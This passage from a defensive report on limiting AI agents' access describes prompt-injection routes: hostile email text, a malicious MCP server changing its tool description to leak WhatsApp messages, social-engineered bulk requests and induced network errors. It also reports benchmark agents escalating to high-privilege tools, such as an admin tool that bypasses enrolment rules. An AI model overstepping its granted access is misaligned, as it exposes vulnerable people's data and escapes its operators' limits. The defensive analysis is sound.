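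Software can also filter tools at every step. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose risk-aware causal gating, which shows the model only the tools it needs next. Each tool's description lists the facts it needs, the facts it produces and its risk. The software finds the most efficient sequence of calls that would complete the task and shows the model the next tool in that sequence, but hides riskier tools until the necessary authorisation is present. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email cannot see the sending tool until the recipient has been confirmed, and an agent that only has to summarise the email never sees it.

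The cost of a sequence is

cost = number of calls + λ × total risk

where a low-risk call adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk call adds 1 and a high-risk call adds 4. The deployer chooses λ. At λ = 2, a high-risk call costs as much as nine low-risk ones, so the software will take a long detour to avoid it. At λ = 0.5, it sometimes chose a risky shortcut that the gate then blocked, and the agent completed only 89% of tasks.

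Iyer and Babu compared five ways of choosing which tools to show an agent, using 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looked useful before anyone had authorised it. They attacked each of these tasks with three wordings, for 240 attacks per method. The agent was a simple program that obeyed a hostile instruction whenever it could see the tool.

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Successful attacks |
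|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 26 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Every tool that could run now | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next useful tool, whatever its risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% |

All five methods completed every task. Iyer and Babu then repeated the last two rows with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, and got 25% and 0% with each. Such different models are unlikely to be equally easy to fool. The test forced models to choose a tool where possible, and the method that ignored risk left the dangerous tool visible in 25% of attacks. The figures therefore mostly measure which tools the software showed the models. They support hiding tools but are weak evidence of how the models would behave with a real choice.

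The zero also depends on who can supply the authorisation. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if hostile text can mark a recipient as confirmed. In their benchmark, reading an email can establish both that the recipient is confirmed and that deletion is approved. They specify that these facts come from verified metadata or the user's own actions, never from the message text. But metadata can show only who sent a message, not whether the user wants to delete it, so a real deployment would need better evidence for deletion. Gating also doesn't stop an agent from passing bad arguments to an authorised tool, so the relief agent would still need the check on record numbers.

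AgenTRIM also restricts the tools an agent can see at each step, according to Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They note that the guarantees of systems such as Progent, MiniScope and AgenTRIM hold whatever the model does, but that these systems don't show the model how powerful the remaining tools are.

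### Who writes the rules

A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can request a set of permissions in advance. An agent may have only a sentence from its user. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a site for managing code. The right rule would let the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, someone or something has to write a new rule, but by then the agent may have read hostile text in the issue. Clearing the agent's memory before writing the new rule is safer but loses useful context.

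Another criticism of Progent in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* is that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. The paper also warned in March 2026 that hostile tool results could loosen Progent's rules during an update. Progent's May 2026 version uses the solver to detect this loosening, and an approver then has to refuse the change.

These methods don't help if the request itself is the attack. Suppose a man posing as head office persuades a local operator to ask the agent for "the full list for District 4, for tomorrow's coordination meeting". A system that derives its rules from the request would let the agent read 5,000 records because the task needs them, and every call would pass the check. Progent's solver would find no expansion of the rules, since they were already broad. PAuth would authorise the same lookups because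 they faithfully carry out the task. Hostile files can't change CapScope's ceiling, because the software sets it before the agent reads them, but the ceiling still depends on the request.

The organisation can deal with this by setting a fixed outer limit that no request can change, and permitting only calls that satisfy both that limit and the rules derived from the request. Progent supports general rules that apply to every task. If the outer limit is the 20 households in the current batch, the request for District 4 fails however convincing it is. An operator who needs the list would have to get it another way, with a person checking the reason. The outer limit makes the derived rules less important for the relief agent, whose job is so repetitive that it could probably do without them.

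### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

Rules usually leave an agent with more than one tool that could do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests which ones agents choose. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, government and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six simulated tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. Each tool can complete the task alone. Two AI models checked this, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

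The agent has up to five turns. Its first call to each low-privilege tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. High-privilege tools always work the first time. The main score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before it has tried all three low-privilege ones. In one scenario, a user asks for a student to be enrolled in a biology course. Qwen3-4B tried a low-privilege enrolment tool, which was briefly unavailable. It then used an administrator's tool that bypasses the enrolment rules, without first trying the other two low-privilege tools.

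Six of the eleven models in the main comparison did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Temporary errors made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The scenarios closest to the relief organisation's main worry are those where the powerful tool exposes more data than the task needs. Rates in these scenarios ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

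General safety training didn't reliably help agents choose the least powerful tool for a harmless task, which is a different skill from refusing a harmful request. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. The score for harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5% in one model and from 41.9% to 6.7% in the other. Excessive use of privilege fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in the first model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the second.

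Telling models to use the least privilege reduced the problem, but became less effective as tools failed. Training aimed at this behaviour worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed models 1,994 examples of good choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with low-privilege tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B dropped from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. The training scenarios differed from those in the test but had the same pattern of failures, in which a second attempt always works. The models may therefore have partly learned that retrying works, which would help them less when a service stays down.

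In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues used the same 544 scenarios to test whether it helps to tell agents how powerful their tools are. They labelled each tool as one that reads, writes or administers, and rated its privilege from 1 to 10. They tested eight models with no guidance, with the labels alone, with only an instruction to use the least privilege, and with both. A control condition added irrelevant labels about response times.

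The privilege labels made most models less likely to escalate too early. For Qwen3.5-397B the rate fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, and adding the instruction brought it down to 2.9%. The irrelevant labels didn't lower the rate for any model. But the benchmark's main score doesn't count cases where an agent tries each low-privilege tool once and then uses a high-privilege one, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% without guidance, yet it used a high-privilege tool in 87.3% of scenarios. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted how often agents finished the task without any high-privilege tool.

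| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

On this measure, labels alone did little for most models. They mainly led agents to try the low-privilege tools before escalating. The instruction helped more, probably because it told agents to retry a failed tool. Claude's figures were low because it usually tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The benchmark counts that as an unfinished task, but it may be the best response for an agent handling household addresses.

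Labels can also mislead. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the cost labels with random numbers, the two small models tested still followed the labels about as closely as before. An attacker who could edit a tool's description might therefore make a dangerous tool look low-cost.

The exact rates are uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B escalated early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study but only 12.9% in the repeat, where it often responded to errors by calling tools that didn't exist. Parkinson and colleagues ran each condition once. They used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but tested the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models may behave differently. Both studies still support removing powerful tools that an agent doesn't need, so that the relief agent, for example, has no bulk export to fall back on.

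### What simulated failures show about field networks

On the benchmark, a low-privilege tool fails once and then recovers, and a powerful tool never fails. The relief organisation's network could be down for 72 hours. Retrying wouldn't help during that time, and a more powerful tool would probably fail too. The benchmark percentages therefore can't predict how often the relief agent would escalate.

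The two studies show that errors can change an agent's choice of tool. Parkinson and colleagues reran three small models without any tool failures. One of them, Qwen3-8B, used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 70.4% when the low-privilege tools failed at first. A field network could produce such errors continually. An opponent who controls the network could also cause them deliberately, for instance by blocking the narrow lookup service while leaving a broader one available. This attack would need no hostile text, though neither study tested it.

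The benchmark also leaves out a common problem with poor connections, where a call can succeed but its reply gets lost. The agent sees an error and tries again. Repeating a lookup does no harm, but repeating an order to send a truck might send two. Each order could carry a unique number so that the service ignores duplicates.

Before deployment, the organisation could record failures on its own network and replay them to the agent with invented household data. The replay should include long outages and lost replies. The organisation should count how often the agent waits, reports a failure, or asks for broader access.

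### Tools that arrive through MCP

Many deployers don't write all their own tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and an MCP client inside the application calls them. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

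A deployer who adds one of these servers may be adding more access than the task needs. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, warns that adoption has outpaced the protocol's security model. Five of its findings bear directly on what an agent can reach:

| Finding | What could go wrong in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Authorisation is optional, and many servers don't even check who is calling | Anyone on the local network could call the household lookup |
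| Servers that do identify callers often don't check their roles | An agent that should only read records could delete them |
| The protocol doesn't require tokens to expire or provide for cancelling them | A token from a seized laptop could keep working |
| An approved server can often change what it does without new approval | A mapping server could add a tool that asks for every address |
| The GitHub server can get access to all of a user's repositories, public and private | A server for shared files could expose every district's folder |

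The GitHub problem has occurred in practice. GitHub stores programmers' code in private or public repositories. The NSA describes how broad permissions let a malicious or compromised tool read private repositories and copy what it found into public ones.

Researchers have also shown that a server can silently change a tool's description. They connected a malicious server to an application that already used a trusted server for WhatsApp messages. The malicious server first presented a harmless tool description, then replaced it after the second use with one that manipulated the application into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. Someone reviewing the tools at installation would have seen only the harmless description.

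A deployer can store a fingerprint of each tool's description when approving the tool, then block the tool if the description changes. This won't detect a change in the server's behaviour if the description stays the same. For private data, the NSA recommends that organisations run their own server, which also lets staff decide when to install a new version. The agency also suggests denying servers access to files and networks they don't need, and sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses.

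Rules also need to identify both the tool and its server. Attackers have exploited software that confuses two tools with the same name. If a hostile server offered its own `get_delivery`, a rule that checked only the tool's name might let the agent send that server the record numbers of households due for a delivery.

Other add-ons can bring similar risks. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are packages that add abilities to an agent, and found that 6,590, nearly one in ten, could take actions beyond the user's task. Restricting those skills cut such actions by 88.56%, and legitimate tasks still worked. The remaining actions are a reason to review individual skills and install as few as possible.

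The NSA's findings refer to the MCP specification of 25 November 2025. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* quotes newer guidance, from 2026, which recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more only when necessary. It also requires servers to recognise that a broader scope includes narrower ones. This guidance addresses blanket access, but it doesn't stop an approved server from changing its tools. Some servers may still run an older version of the protocol, so a deployer should test each server by calling it without a token, with an expired token, and with a token that lacks the necessary scope. All three calls should fail.

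## Issuing credentials that are worth little when stolen

Someone who copies the `get_delivery` tool's database credential can bypass the tool's rules. The credential therefore needs its own limits, which the database has to check on every call.

Many agents have credentials with almost no limits. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Back to the Future*, in which two of its specialists describe how developers give agents long-lived API keys because that is often the quickest way to get a prototype working. An API key is a fixed secret that a program presents in place of a password. It gives broad access to a service, works for anyone who has it, and often sits unprotected in a configuration file or a log.

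### How an agent gets a token

A safer design separates an agent's identity from its permissions. The agent proves which program it is, then uses that proof to get a short-lived token for a particular service. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, explain how to do this with existing standards. They wrote the draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. For the relief agent, the process could work like this:

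1. When the agent starts, an identity service checks what software is running and where. If the checks pass, it issues a short-lived certificate containing the agent's name and a public key. The agent's software keeps the matching private key.
2. The software asks an authorisation server for access to batch 7, using the private key to prove the agent's identity.
3. The server checks its rules and returns a signed access token that lists the limits on its use.
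4. The software sends the token to the household database along with a lookup.
5. The database checks the signature and the limits, then returns the record or refuses.

SPIFFE, a widely used framework for identifying running programs, covers the first step. It gives each program a name made up of the organisation's domain and a path within it. It can also issue certificates and keys automatically, so staff don't need to copy a permanent secret into the agent's settings. The identity service can repeat its checks at each renewal, so it could refuse a new certificate if someone had altered the agent's software. Kasselman and colleagues leave the choice of checks to the deployer but suggest that higher-risk systems may need several independent ones.

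Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. In the relief case, the database has to check the signature and compare the household number with the batch. In its security advice on agents, Microsoft recommends that every service repeat such checks on each call, since relying on an earlier check makes the least careful service the weak point.

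### What each limit stops

| Limit | What it helps against | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Use of the token for other actions or records | Anything within the scope |
| Intended recipient | A tool that passes the token to another service | Use it at the named service |
| Lifetime | Someone finding the token in an old log | Copy data quickly before it expires |
| Number of uses | Bulk copying and repeated requests | Use the token before its owner does |
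| Binding to a key | A copy taken from a log or message | Use the token on a machine that holds the key |

An ordinary OAuth scope might offer only a broad permission, such as "read households". NIST mentions an extension, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets software ask for more specific permissions. The relief agent could use it to request access to batch 7 only.

The intended recipient matters because tools sometimes receive tokens. If the agent sends the mapping company a token that names only the mapping service, a dishonest employee there can't use it to open the household database. This works only if the database refuses tokens that name other services.

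A single-use token is hard to exploit after its owner has used it, but it works badly over a poor connection. If the database returns a record and the reply gets lost, the agent has used its token and still has no address. Limiting how many different households the agent can look up avoids this problem, because repeating a lookup doesn't count against the limit.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. To bind a token to a key instead, the authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key or certificate in the token, and the database accepts the token only with proof that the sender has the matching private key.

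Mutual TLS is one way to provide that proof. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the agent's software also proves its identity, using its private key. A thief who has copied the token but not the key can't set up the connection the token requires. But many networks have a proxy or load balancer that ends one encrypted connection and starts another. Kasselman and colleagues warn that this breaks the link between the agent's identity and the call, because the connection that reaches the database comes from the proxy.

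Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) avoids this by adding a signed proof to each request. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token, so it can pass through a proxy intact. An eavesdropper might send the same proof again, so the database should accept each proof only briefly and reject repeated numbers. DPoP doesn't sign the body of the request, so a compromised proxy could change a household number sent there. To prevent this, the organisation would need a method that also signs the body, such as HTTP Message Signatures, which Kasselman and colleagues describe.

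Neither method stops an attacker who controls the agent. If a hostile message causes the model to look up the wrong household, the agent's software will sign that request like any other. A security chip can stop someone from copying the private key, but an intruder on the running machine may still be able to make the chip sign requests. Key binding is therefore most useful against people who find or intercept a token elsewhere.

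### How many records a stolen token exposes

If a token can't be renewed, the most a thief can read with it is

records exposed = the smallest of: records in scope, maximum number of records, and reading speed × time left

Suppose the database in the invented relief case returns up to 100 records a minute, and a thief copies a token as soon as the server issues it.

| Stolen token | What limits the loss | Records exposed |
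|---|---|---|
| One hour, all districts | Time | 6,000 |
| One hour, one district | Scope | 5,000 |
| Five minutes, one district | Time | 500 |
| One hour, one batch | Scope | 20 |

A one-hour limit on the token protects none of a district's 5,000 records, because a thief can copy them all in 50 minutes. To reduce the loss to 20 records by shortening the token's lifetime alone, it would have to expire after 12 seconds, which would make it nearly useless on a slow field connection. Limiting the token to one batch also keeps the loss to 20 records and still gives the agent an hour to work.

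Capping a district token at 20 records would also limit the loss to 20, but the thief could choose which 20, and that might be enough for an armed group looking for particular families. A token for batch 7 opens only the 20 households the dispatch office has chosen, so it is the better choice when the organisation knows the batch in advance.

These figures also depend on the thief being unable to get another token. Someone who takes the agent's private key could keep requesting five-minute tokens and still copy a district in 50 minutes. The authorisation server should issue tokens only for batches that the dispatch office has opened, and apply the daily limit of 200 households across all of the agent's tokens. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on aggregation among the main unresolved problems in authorising agents, so a deployer shouldn't assume that standard software can enforce a limit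 across tokens.

### Acting on a user's behalf

An agent often works for a particular person, who can most easily give it access by sharing their password. NIST objects that this hides who acted, because the log shows the same name for the person and the agent.

OAuth lets an operator approve access without sharing a password. She signs in to the authorisation server through her browser and approves the request. The server gives the agent's software a one-time code, and the software proves its own identity when it exchanges the code for a token. In the design by Kasselman and colleagues, the token names the operator in one field and the agent in another. The database must use both names to decide whether to allow a call.

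An agent may use a tool that has to call another service. If the tool forwards the token it received, every service along the way gets a credential it could steal or misuse. With OAuth token exchange, the tool instead sends the agent's token to the authorisation server and asks for a new one for the next service. The server can name that service as the only recipient, reduce the scope and keep the operator's name. The server may not reduce the scope unless a rule requires it, so the deployer has to write that rule.

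For tools made up of several smaller services, Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which carry the details of one transaction. In their example, an attacker finds an ordinary access token in a log or crash report and uses it to start a new transaction for a larger amount. A transaction token would fail because it is tied to the original amount. In the relief case, a transaction token for household 1,042 couldn't open the record for household 1,043.

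If an operator approves an action by clicking "allow" in the agent's own window, the database has to rely on the agent's report that she did. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server to confirm the approval, for example by sending a request to the operator's phone, and to issue a grant that the service can check. They acknowledge that the protocol they suggest for this doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval partway through a task.

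### Narrowing a token with a macaroon

Token exchange requires a call to the authorisation server each time someone needs a narrower token. A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets its holder narrow it without contacting the server. This is called attenuation, which means deriving a weaker credential from a stronger one, with limits that the new holder can't remove.

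Macaroons rely on HMAC, a keyed hash function that takes a secret key and a message and produces a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but working back from the code to the key is practically impossible.

Suppose the household database has a secret key, K. It gives head office a macaroon that contains an identifier and a signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

This macaroon opens all 40,000 records. Before passing it to the agent, head office's software adds the limit "batch 7". It uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

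s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "batch 7")

The agent's software then starts a sub-agent to check five addresses against a map. It adds another limit in the same way:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "stops 1 to 5")

| Holder | Limits in the macaroon | Signature it holds | Records it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office | None | s₀ | 40,000 |
| Agent | Batch 7 | s₁ | 20 |
| Sub-agent | Batch 7, stops 1 to 5 | s₂ | 5 |

To look up a household, the sub-agent sends the identifier, both limits and s₂. The database starts from K and recomputes the three signatures in order. If the last one matches s₂, nobody has altered or removed a limit. The database then checks that the household satisfies both limits.

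An attacker who takes over the sub-agent and wants all 20 households in the batch would have to remove the limit "stops 1 to 5". The macaroon without that limit needs the signature s₁, which the attacker can't calculate from s₂. They could add a new limit, "stops 1 to 20", because that requires only s₂, but the database applies every limit, so the macaroon would still open only five records.

The protection fails if software passes on an earlier signature. A sub-agent that also received s₁ could drop the last limit, and an attacker who controls the agent's software could send s₁ to anyone. The macaroon lets the agent give a sub-agent less access but doesn't force the agent to do so. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it unless one of its limits requires proof that they hold a key. The database should refuse any macaroon with a limit it doesn't recognise,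 since ignoring "stops 1 to 5" would quadruple the sub-agent's access.

A macaroon can limit the number of lookups, but the database has to keep a single count for all the macaroons derived from that macaroon.

Issuing every token from a central server involves different trade-offs:

| Question | Macaroon | Central server |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent narrow access while the server is unreachable? | Yes | No |
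| Who applies new rules? | The database, when someone uses the macaroon | The server, before it issues each token |
| Where is the record of who received access? | With each holder, if they keep one | On the server |
| How can staff cancel only the sub-agent's access? | Add a block for its macaroon at the database | Cancel its token |

For the relief organisation, a central server would issue only about ten tokens a day for the main agent, one per batch. That is a small burden, and head office gets a record of each token. Macaroons become more attractive if the agent starts many sub-agents or often loses contact with head office while it can still reach the database.

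Macaroons fit less well if the organisation also runs a copy of the database on a field laptop. The laptop needs the secret key K to check a macaroon's signature, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with no limits. A token with an ordinary public-key signature avoids this, because the laptop needs only the public key to check it.

### Credential brokers

Even a narrow token is safer if the agent never has it. Kasselman and colleagues say that the language model must not have access to credentials, because a hostile message could lead it to reveal or misuse them. The software around the model can still hold a token under that rule, but a credential broker moves the token into a separate program.

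With a broker, the agent can request a household lookup without sending a credential. The enforcement point checks the request. If the request is approved, the broker attaches a token, sends the call to the database and returns only the result to the agent. An attacker who reads the agent's memory, files or prompts won't find the token. Bu (2026), in an email to the IETF group that works on these standards, adds that the component using the credentials can still apply a narrower policy if prompt injection has misdirected the agent's planner.

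The software company Project Navi proposed a similar separation to NIST for agents that write software. It would put the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a runner with special privileges in separate containers. The agent would receive temporary permissions, called leases, and some actions would need a person's informed consent. A deployer would still have to test whether the barriers between the containers hold.

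A hijacked agent can still do harm through the broker. In the relief case, it could look up the households in the open batch and, if its permissions allow, email their addresses to an outsider or edit a route sheet to send a truck to the wrong place. The broker can't recognise these calls as malicious when they satisfy its rules. With the broker, though, the attacker loses access when staff stop the agent, because there is no token to steal and use later.

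The broker is also a target because it holds credentials for everything the agent uses. If the relief organisation's broker has a permanent token for the whole database, a thief who steals that token can reach 40,000 records, even though the agent can read only 20. The organisation can reduce this risk by letting the broker request tokens only for open batches. It could also run a separate broker for each district. Breaking into one then wouldn't expose the others, as long as they don't share a machine or an administrator account.

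### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers showed how much damage they can do with a store of tokens. Salesloft, a sales software company, offered an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers connected to other services, including Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records. Each connection used OAuth tokens, and Drift's cloud environment held tokens for many customers.

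According to SecurityWeek, the attackers first got into Salesloft's GitHub account, then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and stole the tokens. The tokens let them contact Drift customers' systems directly, so they did not need to trick the chat agent.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers next counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in customers' Salesforce systems, then exported large amounts of data. In one query, they requested up to 10,000 support cases. They searched the exported data for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. These credentials could give access to systems that Drift itself had no permission to reach.

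Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that the breach affected them. The true number probably lies between these figures, because the first may include organisations that lost nothing and the second omits any affected organisation that had not yet investigated the breach or chose not to disclose it.

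| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8 August | Earliest known date of the thefts from Salesforce customers |
| 9 August | Attackers used tokens for Drift Email to read a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's active tokens |
| 28 August | Google confirmed the theft of the email tokens and announced that it had revoked them |
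| 7 September | Salesforce and Salesloft restored their connection |

The attackers therefore had about 12 days to use the Salesforce tokens. Shortening the lifetimes of access tokens wouldn't have prevented this on its own, because the attackers also stole refresh tokens, which let software get new access tokens without asking the user again. A cap on how much Drift could export might have helped more, since a sales chat agent probably had little reason to download thousands of support cases at once.

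Binding the tokens to keys would have stopped the attackers only if the keys were out of their reach. If Drift had stored the keys and tokens in the same AWS environment, the attackers could have taken both. A simpler measure, accepting Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, could have let Salesforce block some of the traffic. Larsen and colleagues list addresses that the attackers used, including several exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Salesforce could have refused requests from those addresses, but an attacker working from inside Drift's servers would have passed the check.

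Withdrawing the access also took more than one step. Salesloft at first indicated that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. Google's investigators later confirmed the theft of the email tokens and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Customers also had to search the exported data for passwords and keys and replace them, because revoking Drift's tokens did not protect the other systems those secrets opened.

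### Why revocation takes time

Revoking a token means cancelling it before it expires. How soon this takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. Many tokens are self-contained, so the service can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorisation server. This is fast, but the service will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. Alternatively, the service can check each token with the authorisation server, a method called introspection. A cancellation then takes effect at the next check, but this works only while the server is reachable.

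In the relief case, suppose a thief copies a one-hour, self-contained token for a district, and staff notice and cancel it after ten minutes. The thief has already read up to 1,000 records. Because the token is self-contained, the database still accepts it, and the thief can read the district's other 4,000 records in the next 40 minutes. If the database had checked the token with the authorisation server at least once a minute, the thief could have read at most another 100. With a token for a single batch, the thief could have read only 20 records in total, with or without those checks, even if nobody noticed the theft.

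A third approach is for the authorisation server to notify services when something changes. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices. A service notified of a revoked session or a suspected theft must promptly stop relying on old tokens and saved decisions. But notices can't reach a service that is offline, so tokens stored on field equipment need separate planning.

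Staff also have to cancel access in the right order. If they revoke an access token but leave the agent's refresh token or identity active, its software can request a new one. Microsoft advises organisations to build a fast shutdown that invalidates credentials and tokens, and to practise using it. It also warns that sharing a secret between several agents makes revocation slow and incomplete. For example, if the relief organisation's three agents shared one key, revoking it to stop a suspicious agent would also stop deliveries by the other two, so staff might hesitate.

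People may not react quickly enough on their own. Elastic measured an average of eight minutes between an infection and the use of stolen credentials, which leaves little time to notice an alert, identify the token and decide what to do. Revocation is still essential, especially when a credential can be renewed, but it works best as a supplement to issuing narrow tokens.

### Where NIST and the IETF stand

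Neither organisation has finished its standards work on agent identity. NIST's project began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Booth and colleagues asked for advice on how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, how one party should delegate authority to another, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. They considered OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP as possible building blocks. They limited the first phase to agents within organisations and left out external agents from untrusted sources.

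On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which apply to online services more broadly. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles for agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should also keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

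NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a detailed practice guide to help close the gap. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract for a talk scheduled for 10 November, still described the demonstration project as planned. The concept paper had received more than 600 responses by the time the abstract was written.

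The IETF's workload identity working group, WIMSE, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a version under the group's own name in September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the document, but it could still change substantially before the IETF publishes it. The July draft mostly combines existing standards, so a deployer can already use many of its parts. It doesn't explain how to turn a task such as "plan tomorrow's deliveries" into a list of permissions, or standardise the rules for granting them. The relief organisation would still have to decide that one batch means 20 named households.

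## Separating data into compartments

A token for batch 7 opens only 20 household records, but copies of those records can remain after the token expires. If the relief agent's memory keeps every batch it plans, then after 200 days the memory, like the log, could hold records for all 40,000 households, and someone who took over the agent could read them without a database token. Narrow tools and tokens limit what an agent can fetch, but to limit what builds up over time, the organisation has to divide the data into compartments, each with its own access list, storage and keys.

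### Where to draw the lines

| Divide by | Example from the invented case | What the division limits |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Donor reports use totals and never addresses | What someone gains by taking over the reporting agent |
| Place | Each of the 8 districts has its own records | What a threatened local operator can hand over |
| Source | A partner charity's list stays apart from the organisation's own | Harm to a partner that shared data on strict terms |
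| Harm if disclosed | The reasons why 400 households are in hiding | The worst single loss |

Dividing data along all of these lines at once would be unmanageable, because eight districts, three tasks, two sources and two levels of harm make 96 compartments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that storage and complexity multiply with the number of boundaries. In its example, a claims office filters one shared store for most data and keeps only the most restricted class in a separate store.

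For the relief organisation, location is probably the best main basis for dividing the data, because each batch lies within one district and a local operator rarely needs records from another. It could add a ninth compartment for the reasons some households are in hiding, which the planning agent never needs. The district stores would still contain those households' addresses, but a thief couldn't tell which of the 5,000 belonged to people in hiding.

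The organisation can check its choice of compartments by counting how many each task in a typical week would need. If most tasks need only one, the boundaries are sensible. If operators often need a neighbouring district's data, they may start emailing each other spreadsheets, which no access list covers.

### Stores, keys, indexes and agents

Separate databases are the simplest barrier. District 4's database rejects a token issued for District 3, however the agent words its query. Separate encryption keys protect copies of the data, such as backups and stolen disks. If all eight databases share one key, anyone who gets that key and the backups can read everything.

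A search index needs to be separated in the same way as the database because it holds the words of every record, or a numerical version of them. The last layer to separate is the agent itself, with an instance for each district that has its own process, memory and credentials.

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends that software outside the model check which person or object a question is about, which body of data it needs and which fields the user may see. These checks should come before the system shows any possible matches. Suppose an operator in District 3 asks about a man called Hassan, and the agent replies, "Do you mean Hassan in District 3 or Hassan in District 6?" That reply reveals that someone called Hassan is registered in District 6, even if the agent then refuses to open his record.

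### One filtered agent or one per district

| | One agent with filtered access | One agent per district |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One set of stores, settings and memory | Eight sets to update and check |
| Likely failure | A missing filter opens every district | One copy misses an update, or staff paste data between agents |
| Theft of a standing credential | 40,000 records | 5,000 records |
| Theft of the agent's memory after 200 days | 40,000 records | 5,000 records |
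| Questions about several districts | Easy to answer | Someone has to combine the answers |

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) describes a design between these two, meant to let several tenants, such as customers or departments, share one system safely. Copying everything for each tenant would raise the cost with every tenant added, even those that hardly use the system. The design instead keeps the tenants' data apart but shares the language model, which is possible because software outside the model decides what enters each prompt. If the relief organisation used two models, its eight districts could share two deployments instead of running 16, and each district's agent would still have its own store, memory and credentials.

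Arceo and Narsing tested the access checks with three invented departments and 300 documents. Without the checks, 98% to 100% of searches aimed at another department's documents returned at least one of them. The checks reduced this to zero and added about 19 milliseconds to each search. However, Arceo and Narsing built the system themselves, and the result depends on documents being labelled correctly and users being identified correctly. The checks worked equally well when the user's own software ran them, but an attacker who controls that software can skip them. The relief organisation should therefore run the checks on its server, since someone else may get hold of a field laptop.

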